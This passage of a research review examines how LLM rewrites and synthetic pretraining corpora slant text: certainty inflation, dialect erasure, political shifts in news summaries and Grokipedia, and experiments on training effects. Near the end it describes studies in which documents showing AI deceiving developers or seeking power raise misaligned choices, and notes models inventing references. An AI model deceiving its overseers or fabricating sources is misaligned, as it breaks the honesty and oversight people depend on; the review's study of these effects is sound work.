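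It is unclear why the models do this. Belem and colleagues asked the models about each finding separately and found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and how the claim's certainty changed, which is evidence against the idea that models strengthen the claims they agree with. The models may instead have learned the habits of science journalism, or later training may have favored answers that sound decisive. If they learned the habits of science journalism, certainty inflation in a corpus would depend more on the style a prompt asks for than on the subject of the page.

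### Stance and tone in edited essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses human revisions as a baseline for how much LLMs change the same drafts. The drafts were 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

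They turned each draft into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from the first version to the revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. Even for minimal edits, the models' arrows were longer and largely parallel, and led into a region that contained no human essays. Students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, while the models' minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

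The essays may move in the same direction in the embedding mostly because the rewrites are less personal and more formal, with fewer pronouns and more adjectives. The shared direction therefore need not reflect a shared opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the models also pushed the essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they support this mainly with quoted passages rather than a count of essays that changed sides. All 86 essays are about self-driving cars, so the result can't show whether the models push essays toward support for technology in general or only for self-driving cars.

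One of those passages is still hard to dismiss. A student had written that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and dropped the "perhaps".

The same paper includes a separate trial in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were neutral on the question 68.9% more often than essays by people working alone. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them. The trial is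 also about a model composing text, so it is more relevant to textbook-style generation than to rephrasing.

### Sentiment, and why its direction varies

Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions by the models contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the drafts and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Huber and Niklaus (2025) found a different change in tone in *CLEAR*, which used some of the same essays. They had models improve the arguments in these essays, in a second set of student essays and in a collection of very short arguments in English and German. The tone became less positive in every English collection but strongly more positive in the German arguments.

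The contrast between the two languages is weaker evidence than it looks. Huber and Niklaus scored the German texts with a separate classifier, which gave the originals an average probability of only 4% of being positive, so a modest rise would be a large percentage change. Percentages were also misleading in English. For Llama 3.1, the mean shift was +629% while the median was −15%, because dividing by an original score near zero gives a very large result. The average score itself only went from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huber and Niklaus read this as a move toward neutral, which is reasonable, since the originals were mildly positive.

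A generator that flattens tone in this way can still produce a slant, and in different directions on different subjects. Suppose it turns a fraction r₋ of negative texts and a fraction r₊ of positive texts neutral, and leaves everything else alone. If p₋ and p₊ are the shares of negative and positive texts among the sources, and each such change counts as one step, the average shift is

b = r₋p₋ − r₊p₊

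If rewriting neutralizes equal fractions of complaints and praise, text about a subject that people mostly complain about becomes more favorable overall, and text about one they mostly praise becomes less favorable. This shift can occur even if the generator has no bias about either subject.

Something like this appears in Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*. They had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. They also report every kind of change separately, and adding these up by direction gives the following:

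| Model | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Most of the changes in sentiment cancel out, so the headline figure of one summary in five is a poor measure of slant. With 1,000 texts, a gap of less than about three points could easily be chance, which leaves no clear slant in either Llama model. Phi-3-mini, however, made interviews more positive on balance and reviews much more negative, mostly by turning favorable reviews neutral.

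These models are now old, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is also small. But builders use small models as generators, and a builder who tested Phi-3-mini only on interviews would have misjudged its effect on reviews.

### Political leaning in news summaries

The largest of these comparisons covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political news articles. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and ran each browser's own summary function. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the articles and summaries for ideology, anger, fear and attitude toward each party.

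Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a summary with less anger, while only 2.3% of the other articles got a summary that added anger. Partisan articles often got neutral summaries, and neutral articles nearly always stayed neutral. The summaries toned down similar shares of the articles favorable to Democrats (34.9%) and hostile to them (33.3%). They toned down 41.2% of the articles favorable to Republicans but only 22.6% of the hostile ones, and this gap appeared in all three browsers.

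This sounds like a slant against Republicans, and article by article it is one. But the sample had 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favorable to them. Putting those numbers into the formula above gives

b = 0.226 × 4,203/13,777 − 0.412 × 835/13,777 ≈ +0.04

so the summaries as a whole were slightly more favorable to Republicans than the articles were. (Neutral articles that gained a stance are too few to change the sign.) The same calculation for Democrats also gives a small positive number, because political news is mostly critical of both parties. Which result counts as the slant depends on the question. A student trained on the summaries would read less criticism of Republicans than in the original articles, but it would lose an even larger proportion of the praise.

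Xia and colleagues suggest that the uneven softening may reflect how writers express the two stances, since some kinds of praise are easier to cut from a summary than a report of criticism. Even so, the text would be just as slanted for a model trained on it. However, their check of the rating model is limited for a difference of this kind. They compared its labels with human ones on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and its labels for the attitude to Republicans were right 82% of the time.

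The choice of browser made a large difference. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found differences between model families too. Each model received equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and combined them into a summary. For Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, 44% to 54% of the output leaned left, while for two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, 63% and 66% leaned right. Centrist material made up a third of the input but only 4% to 22% of the output.

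The shift away from the center is surprising given the browser study, where summaries moved toward neutral. But the tasks differ, since a model that merges several articles has to select from them, and a single strong claim may be more likely to be kept than a balanced paragraph. The difference between model families is more useful to corpus builders, who mostly choose generators by benchmark scores.

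### Added facts and missing ones

Xia and colleagues also checked every sentence of the summaries against its article. On average, 82.8% of the sentences in a summary were fully supported by the source, 2.5% contradicted it, and 14.7% contained something it neither supported nor contradicted. A closer look at 880 sentences suggested that most of the unsupported material was loose wording or background information, and that the background tended to be true. Only about 5% of the inaccuracies were inventions.

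This is fairly reassuring for a news reader but less so for a corpus, because a generator could add true background to one side's case more often than to the other's. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy hardly varied with the politics of the outlet, which rules out one crude form of slant, but they did not analyze which side the additions favored.

Some of the material that models fabricate matches the style of the source. Huber and Niklaus noticed that when an essay included references, Llama 3.1 added more references that did not exist. They saw this while reading ten texts from each collection, so we don't know how often it happens. A filter that selects fluent, well-sourced prose would probably keep such a passage.

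Summaries also omit some parts of a text more than others. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each part. The summaries matched the beginning best on average, and in about 6% of cases they favored the beginning over the middle by a clear margin. A summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints will lose some of the complaints. News stories usually open with what an institution did and give the objections later, so summaries could leave out more of what objectors said than of what officials said. This last inference is a guess, because the study did not measure who was speaking.

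### Dialect

Rewriting also removes regional English. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts, including Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and an American comparison group. They listed 108 expressions typical of the three varieties and counted how many survived when five small open models rewrote the texts to make them more professional, to improve their clarity, or to improve them while preserving the writer's cultural voice. In a typical case, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

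The paper reports an average erasure rate of 10.26% per text, but when instructed to sound professional, the models erased 53.1% of all the listed expressions. The gap probably arises because the lower figure includes texts with nothing to erase. The corpus contains only 624 of the expressions, so more than half the texts must have none. The paper says that it excludes such texts, but the sample sizes it reports are those of the full collection. The 53.1% is therefore the better guide to how often models erase an expression that is present. Politeness and other social markers were erased most often, at 71.5%, compared with 37.1% for regional vocabulary.

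Similarity scores would not have revealed this erasure of the writers' English. Mistral-7B, from the same family as WRAP's generator, erased the most and also had the highest embedding similarity to its sources, 0.857. Qwen3-8B erased the least and had the lowest similarity, 0.589, so choosing between the two by similarity would have favored Mistral-7B. Across all outputs, raising the erasure rate from zero to 20% would be expected to lower similarity only from 0.748 to 0.730.

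Asking for a more professional text encourages some of this erasure, and telling models to preserve the cultural voice reduced the average erasure by 29%. But models tend to favor standard English even when they aren't asked for professional text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that five of six models preferred a Standard American version when the context was a real tweet in African American English.

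Whether the loss of dialect counts as a slant in the sense used here depends on what is being measured. It does for any measure of how people in Lagos or Singapore write. It could also change the attitudes expressed in a corpus if the removed expressions carry respect, doubt or irony that the standard wording lacks. Navneet and colleagues argue that they do, but did not test this with speakers of the three varieties.

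### Rewrites made for pretraining

Several models in these studies have also written pretraining text. Gold and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for their German corpus, *Recycling the Web* used Llama 3.3 70B, and WRAP used an early Mistral-7B. But the instructions in the studies differed from those used to produce pretraining text. A request for a newspaper report or a more persuasive essay calls for a change of tone, whereas a request for a plain paraphrase does not. A summary has to drop most of its source, so its omissions are weak evidence of what a rewrite of similar length would leave out. Many of the sources were also single sentences, student essays or news articles, whereas a web crawl is full of recipes, forum posts and advertisements.

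*RePro* comes closer, because it compares rewrites from actual pretraining prompts on 30,000 web documents. A language model extracted the key points of each source and checked whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. Rewrites from the generator that Yu and Xiong trained to be faithful supported 95% of the key points. They omitted up to 92% fewer points than rewrites from the WRAP and *Recycling the Web* prompts.

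This check looks for the source's content in the rewrite, so it detects what the generator left out but not what it added. In one example printed in *RePro*, the source is a list of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. According to *RePro*, the older methods added material that was not in the list, in one case the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The faithful generator also departed from the list, although *RePro* describes it as keeping strictly to the source. Its rewrite says that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the list does not mention, and it turns a count of deaths into a count of casualties, a word that normally includes the wounded.

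These examples also show certainty inflation. On a page of interview questions, someone began an answer to a programming puzzle with "i THINK". The rewrite states the answer as fact, and the page's quality score rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th. Most of that gain probably came from tidier formatting, and the answer is right. But a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring rewrites would keep this one and discard the hedged original.

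Finding such shifts at scale requires a model as the judge, which nearly all these studies use, and the judge may share the generator's tendencies. In the Gallipoli source, people "celebrate" the campaign on ANZAC Day, the Australian and New Zealand day of remembrance. In all four rewrites, which come from both prompted and specially trained generators, they "commemorate" it. The new word is arguably better, and a model that would have made the same choice is unlikely to flag it. But it also changes the attitude expressed, in the same direction each time, though the example covers only a single page.

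## Audits of whole rewritten collections

A whole collection has enough pages on a subject to show whether a slant is systematic or accidental, which the single Gallipoli page could not. Researchers have studied Grokipedia the most. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its Grok model, and Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Nearly all of the launch articles shared a title with a Wikipedia article, so researchers can compare the two collections page by page.

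Grokipedia is not a training corpus, and many of its articles are not rewrites of a single source text. xAI has not disclosed how it produces them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, noticed stray tool-calling text in one published article and found other articles that blended several people into one biography. They infer that Grok looks up outside material as it writes. Differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia can therefore come from what Grok looked up as well as from how it reworded a page.

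### Where the text changed

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the encyclopedia, within days of its launch. They split each article and its Wikipedia counterpart into overlapping 250-token pieces, embedded each piece and measured the cosine similarity between the closest matches. Articles with a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, 56% of the total, had a mean similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, though some of them are also copies. For example, the page on an Indian power station has no notice but matches Wikipedia's wording, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

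Similarity was lower for politics. Articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament averaged below 0.8. Articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial averaged 0.73, against 0.82 for other articles. Part of that gap arises because 93% of the controversial articles lack the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. If they were otherwise ordinary, that mix alone would give an average of roughly

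0.93 × 0.77 + 0.07 × 0.90 ≈ 0.78

so about 0.05 of the difference is left for controversy itself to explain.

The similarity scores measure how much the text changed but not in which direction. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David differs from Wikipedia's because it replaces one long sentence of film titles with a readable account of her career. The entry on media bias in the United States also differs a lot, but the change is political. Wikipedia opens with the partisan newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries, while Grokipedia opens with an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in mainstream news.

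Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cite a source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, against 0.6% of Wikipedia articles. This ninefold difference is partly due to length, since Grokipedia has about twice as many citations in total. Blacklisted sources make up about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, a little under four times their share of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is also bound to do well on its own editors' blacklist, but independent ratings of news sites gave a similar result.

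Triedman is a part-time contractor at Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data. The paper discloses this and states that the work was independent. The data and code are public, so others can rerun the comparison.

The kinds of source also changed. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, using versions from September 2026. Grokipedia cited proportionally less academic work and journalism than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and think-tank or NGO publications. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's most-cited domains, but they studied the launch version and counted websites rather than individual works.

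Some of Grokipedia's sources are Grok's own output. At launch, Grokipedia cited shared conversations with the Grok chatbot 1,050 times. In one, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the reply appears in the first section of the article on him. An auditor who checked that article against its citation would find the claim supported.

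### Which way it moved

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions, using cited news outlets as a proxy for political leaning. They found that 34% were very similar and 66% differed substantially. Among the articles that differed substantially, the cited outlets shifted to the right on average. Across all the articles, the shift was largest for religion, history, and literature and art. But many articles shifted left, and even the substantially different ones cited mostly left-leaning outlets. In an earlier preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), Mohammadi and Yasseri suggested that the pattern might reflect a decision by Grokipedia's creators. The published version omits this suggestion, which seems wise, since only xAI has the prompts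 that could show whether it is true.

An outlet's reputation is an indirect guide to an article's content. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) scored the articles' sentences directly. Their classifier estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. Subtracting Wikipedia's lean from Grokipedia's gives a paired difference like the d defined earlier.

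In February 2026, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The 590 Democratic biographies differed by only 0.001. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of them not of American politicians, the average shift was 0.002. The dilution worked through earlier with invented numbers is visible here in a real collection. Republicans make up 0.6% of the biographies, so their shift adds only

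(572 / 98,013) × 0.126 ≈ 0.0007

to the overall average.

The Democratic average hides a further cancellation. Koch and Posztos had voting records from Congress for 1,022 politicians, which place each on a scale from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). In November 2026, the line that best fitted their biographies was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

The shift is zero at an ideology score of about −0.3. Biographies of Democrats to the left of that point tended to move left, and those of more moderate Democrats tended to move right, so the average shift for Democrats was near zero.

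Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favoring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The evidence for stretching is good, since Grokipedia's lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology as Wikipedia's, both overall and within each party. But the formula also shows a rightward slant on top of the stretching. It moves a politician at the exact center right by 0.067, and it moves a Republican at +0.6 right by 0.20 but a Democrat at −0.6 left by only 0.07.

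Another test was whether Grokipedia gave extra help to candidates whom Musk's political action committee had supported. The shift was 0.172 for the 27 Republicans in races where the committee spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable contests. With groups this small, the test can rule out a large extra shift but not a modest one.

The study's weak point is its classifier, which, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge, can't separate describing a view from taking a side. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability of a conservative author rises from almost zero to almost one. The phrase describes DeWine's position without endorsing it, although "pro-life" is the term that supporters prefer.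 A method that uses no language model gives the study's findings some support. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats.

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It compared six pairs of articles on contested American subjects such as abortion and gun control. Its classifier, trained on newspaper articles, put most pages in both encyclopedias left of center and placed Grokipedia further right in all six pairs. But one sentence that it labeled left-leaning mostly reports the number of people killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting. A classifier that reacts to a sentence's topic will find a shift whenever one article covers more topics than the other.

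### Four models as judges

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined articles about 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article separately on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). The table shows how often each model chose 0, or neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
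|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, so a model from the generator's own family can detect at least some of its slant. But Grok's ratings of the two encyclopedias differed the least, as expected if judges tend to miss habits they share with the generator. The judges' standards of neutrality differ so much that the level of bias in any one column means little, so comparing columns is more useful.

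To find the direction of the slant, Vlahos and colleagues compared the ratings with experts' scores of each politician's party. On Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation that a party stood further right on economics, while Wikipedia showed no significant effect. Wikipedia was more favorable to politicians from parties that support equality for LGBT people, and Grokipedia was less favorable to them. Party positions and other ideological scores explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. The team has not yet compared the models' ratings with human ones.

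### A study that found little change

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*. For 395 popular pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, they extracted who supports or opposes whom in each text. More than 75% of the people and organizations had nearly the same position in both encyclopedias. They also counted sentences of praise and of conflict in the opening sections. Pages with more of either on Wikipedia tended to have more of it on Grokipedia too, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.65.

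The first result is evidence against a wholesale rewriting of political relationships. The correlations are weaker evidence, because if Grok had doubled the praise in every article, the ranking would be unchanged and the correlation would be perfect. Hadad and colleagues did find exceptions that fit the other studies, in that the openings for Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth contain more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's. They also used the launch version, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that more recent articles seem to depend less on Wikipedia's text.

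### Wikipedia as the baseline

A move to the right in Grokipedia could be a correction if Wikipedia, its starting point, already leaned left. The German broadcaster DW cites work from Harvard and the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute that found some left-wing bias in Wikipedia.

The objection affects whether a reader should welcome the movement away from Wikipedia, not the measurements of it. But the pattern Koch and Posztos found doesn't fit a correction well. Removing a uniform left-wing bias would move every politician right by a similar amount. Removing unfairness to Republicans would move Republicans and leave Democrats where they were, which resembles the party averages but doesn't explain why the most liberal Democrats moved left.

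Vlahos and colleagues' results depend less on Wikipedia being neutral, because their judges rated each article on its own. Their definition of neutrality did come from Wikipedia's policy, but when they removed the definition from the prompt and had 100 pairs rated again, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

The studies can't show what causes the slant, because xAI controls the model, the prompt and the choice of sources. A prompt alone can shift an article's framing considerably. Saeed and Razniewski assigned political personas to a model writing encyclopedia articles and scored the framing. On Dutch colonial history, the left-leaning version scored 5.62 higher for criticism of colonialism than the conservative version, and 5.24 higher than the supposedly neutral one.

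### Musk's plan to retrain Grok

In June 2025, four months before Grokipedia launched, Musk announced a more ambitious project, covered in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. Grok 3.5, which Musk said might be released as Grok 4, would rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true. Few developers have so openly described a plan to change a model's views by rewriting its training data.

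The announcement isn't evidence that xAI carried out the plan. xAI released a model named Grok 4 in 2025, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that the composition of Grok's training data is undisclosed. Grokipedia shows that xAI can rewrite reference text at scale, but not that it trained a model on that text.

Grokipedia's later history doesn't settle the question either. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026), DiResta and Robertson report that the site had grown to more than 6 million articles and apparently went through a mass rewrite on March 14. As of early August, they had found no changes to article text after April 24, and Musk had not posted about the site since February. The shifts in American biographies outlasted the March rewrite. In November, Koch and Posztos measured 0.125 for the same Republicans and 0.000 for the same Democrats.

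Other companies' systems already cite Grokipedia in their answers. A March 2026 analysis, which DiResta and Robertson cite, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. A chatbot that looks up an article can repeat its slant in an answer, but looking it up doesn't change the chatbot's parameters the way pretraining would.

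### What an audit of a training corpus would need

Grokipedia's slant can't be used to estimate the slant in Nemotron-CC, Cosmopedia or FinePhrase, whose builders used other generators and had no stated political aim. The FinePhrase template audit didn't measure slant either, since it counted openings rather than opinions. Koch and Posztos's method would work well on corpora that rephrase web pages, with separate results for politicians, countries or religious groups, but it would not suit Cosmopedia's textbook-style passages.

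Even a careful paired comparison would miss pages that have no rewrite. A generator may refuse to rewrite a page on a topic such as drug use or a banned political movement, or may return a sentence or two that avoids the subject. Nemotron-CC's filter for short outputs would remove a brief refusal before anyone examined the corpus.

Suppose a pipeline sends a generator 1,000 pages about a government, half favorable and half critical, and the generator refuses to rewrite 10% of the favorable pages and 40% of the critical ones. The corpus receives 450 favorable rewrites and 300 critical ones, so the favorable share rises from 50% to 60%. This shift would occur even if every rewrite matched its source perfectly and the average d were zero.

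Grokipedia's launch articles were selected in a similar way, though apparently by popularity rather than politics. It had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69% of Wikipedia's readership. Hadad and colleagues estimated that the chance of inclusion was 0.5% for a page with few views and 83% for a page with very many. They could calculate this because Wikipedia's full list of articles is public. An auditor would need a similar list to measure refusals, covering every page the builder sent to the generator, including those for which it returned nothing.

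## Training experiments: does slanted text make a slanted model?

Pretraining text can change a student model's attitudes, in some experiments even when the added text is only about 1% of the corpus. But most of the evidence comes from documents that display an attitude openly, not from rewrites that slightly slant their sources. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant, usually weakens the effect without removing it. Researchers know much less about how the effect grows as the synthetic share of the corpus increases.

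### Partisan news and Reddit posts

The early tests used text written by people. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of news articles or Reddit posts, each left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, to measure the effect of ordinary partisan writing. They then gave the models the political compass test, which turns agreement with 62 statements into a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

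The models generally moved in the expected direction, but most shifts were small. On average, training on Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while training on news articles moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. Left-leaning Reddit posts had a much larger effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Training on more partisan text for more passes did not push the model to the extremes.

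Feng and colleagues also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On one dataset, all four versions had an overall accuracy within half a point of the original model's. But the version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 1.8 points higher than the right-leaning one on hate speech against Black people, and 1.7 points lower on hate speech against white people. These differences largely cancel out in the average, like the invented shifts for nuclear power and wind farms.

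Finished models show a similar pattern. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stance of training documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the answers of the models trained on them, and found an average correlation of 0.88. They note that this correlation does not prove cause. The four pretraining corpora they studied also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own.

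### One claim in five framings

Left-leaning and right-leaning communities discuss different subjects as well as framing them differently. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried to change only the framing. They started with 191,817 claims from two fact-checking datasets, each labeled as supported or refuted by evidence. Llama-3.1-8B restated every claim in five ways: by appeal to authority, consensus or prestige, or in emotional or sensational language. "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that" he was born there. A second model threw out restatements that changed the main assertion, which left about 1.07 million claims including the originals. (The rule wasn't always strict in practice. The emotional version of the Vaughan claim mentions Texas but not Dallas.)

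They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that they gave the finished model a short round of further training, to label claims as supported or refuted. The labels were all correct, and every framing appeared in the training data. The manipulation was in the penalty for mistakes. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on each example,

loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

where wᵢ was 0.3 for false claims in one chosen framing and 1 for everything else. On average, this is like leaving out 70% of those false claims. It therefore resembles a corpus that seldom corrects errors written in, say, an authoritative tone.

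The method worked only under fairly narrow conditions. With 15,000 training examples targeting the authoritative framing, the probability Llama assigned to "supported" for false claims in that framing rose from 0.569 to 0.622. Targeting the consensus, prestige and sensational framings raised it by between 0.018 and 0.033, while targeting the emotional framing lowered it slightly. Weakening the penalty on authoritative claims had the opposite effect in Mistral-7B from its effect in Llama.

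The effect also extended beyond the targeted framing. When the authoritative framing was the target, acceptance of false claims rose by 0.053 in that framing and by 0.047 to 0.056 in all the others, including the original wording. Because the rise was nearly the same size in every framing, it looks more like a general tendency to accept false claims than what De Lima and colleagues call spillover. Weakening the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen false claims raised acceptance even more, by 0.109 on average.

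Balanced accuracy, which counts true and false claims equally, stayed within 0.015 of the baseline, so an average score would not have shown the change. But the baseline was only 0.536, barely better than guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall. The study also didn't include a model trained on one framing alone with the full penalty for mistakes. It shows that uneven correction can make a model more credulous, but it doesn't show that slanted wording alone does.

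### Text about how AI systems behave

Experiments that train models from scratch give stronger evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a last stage of pretraining on better data. They added model-written documents to some of the corpora, making up about 1% of the tokens in each stage. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and behaves either well or badly.

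The test had 2,671 questions, each with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning that the AI would pursue its own ends through means such as deception or power-seeking. In some runs, the synthetic documents were added only during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, and these runs used about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option when told in the prompt that they were AIs.

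| Documents added | When | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, and AI-related text removed | – | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaving well | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| AI behaving well | Very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaving badly | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
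| AI behaving badly | Very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

The documents closely matched the test, with about 2,800 for each question in each version, so some of the effect may come from models learning the answers. Tice and colleagues therefore held out 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. On these questions, adding the documents about good behavior throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents about bad behavior throughout pretraining made no difference, but adding them late did.

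Tice and colleagues also tried something closer to rephrasing. They inserted kind, reliable AI companions into out-of-copyright fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and added 880 million tokens of these stories to midtraining. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the words in fiction go to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't apply a lesson from a story to a decision about its own successor. Either way, a favorable attitude in the background of a text had much less influence than a direct statement of how an AI acts.

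In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into web pages without changing the original text. A generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read part of a page and wrote a reflection on it, following a written list of values. The reflections appeared in about 10% of documents but made up only 0.55% of the tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens with reflections from the start, chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 points less often than one trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the model trained without reflections favored learning and creativity. The training did not target these dilemmas.

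That is a large effect for so little text, but the format of the reflections contributed to it. Each one followed a special marker that also introduced the assistant's replies in post-training, so the model could learn to associate the opinions with the assistant. In smaller runs, models trained on third-person reflections scored about the same on a test of the listed values as models trained without reflections. A news rewrite that says the council "sensibly" closed a clinic has no marker and isn't in the first person, so it may have far less influence on what the assistant later says.

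### Harmful pages rewritten as lessons

The closest case to a corpus deliberately rewritten with a slant comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), led by Pratyush Maini, who also led the work on WRAP. *Safety Pretraining* used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite harmful web text so that it explained the harm, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, producing more than 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues report that the released 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about a trillion tokens, so these rewrites would make up roughly a tenth of the total if each appeared once.

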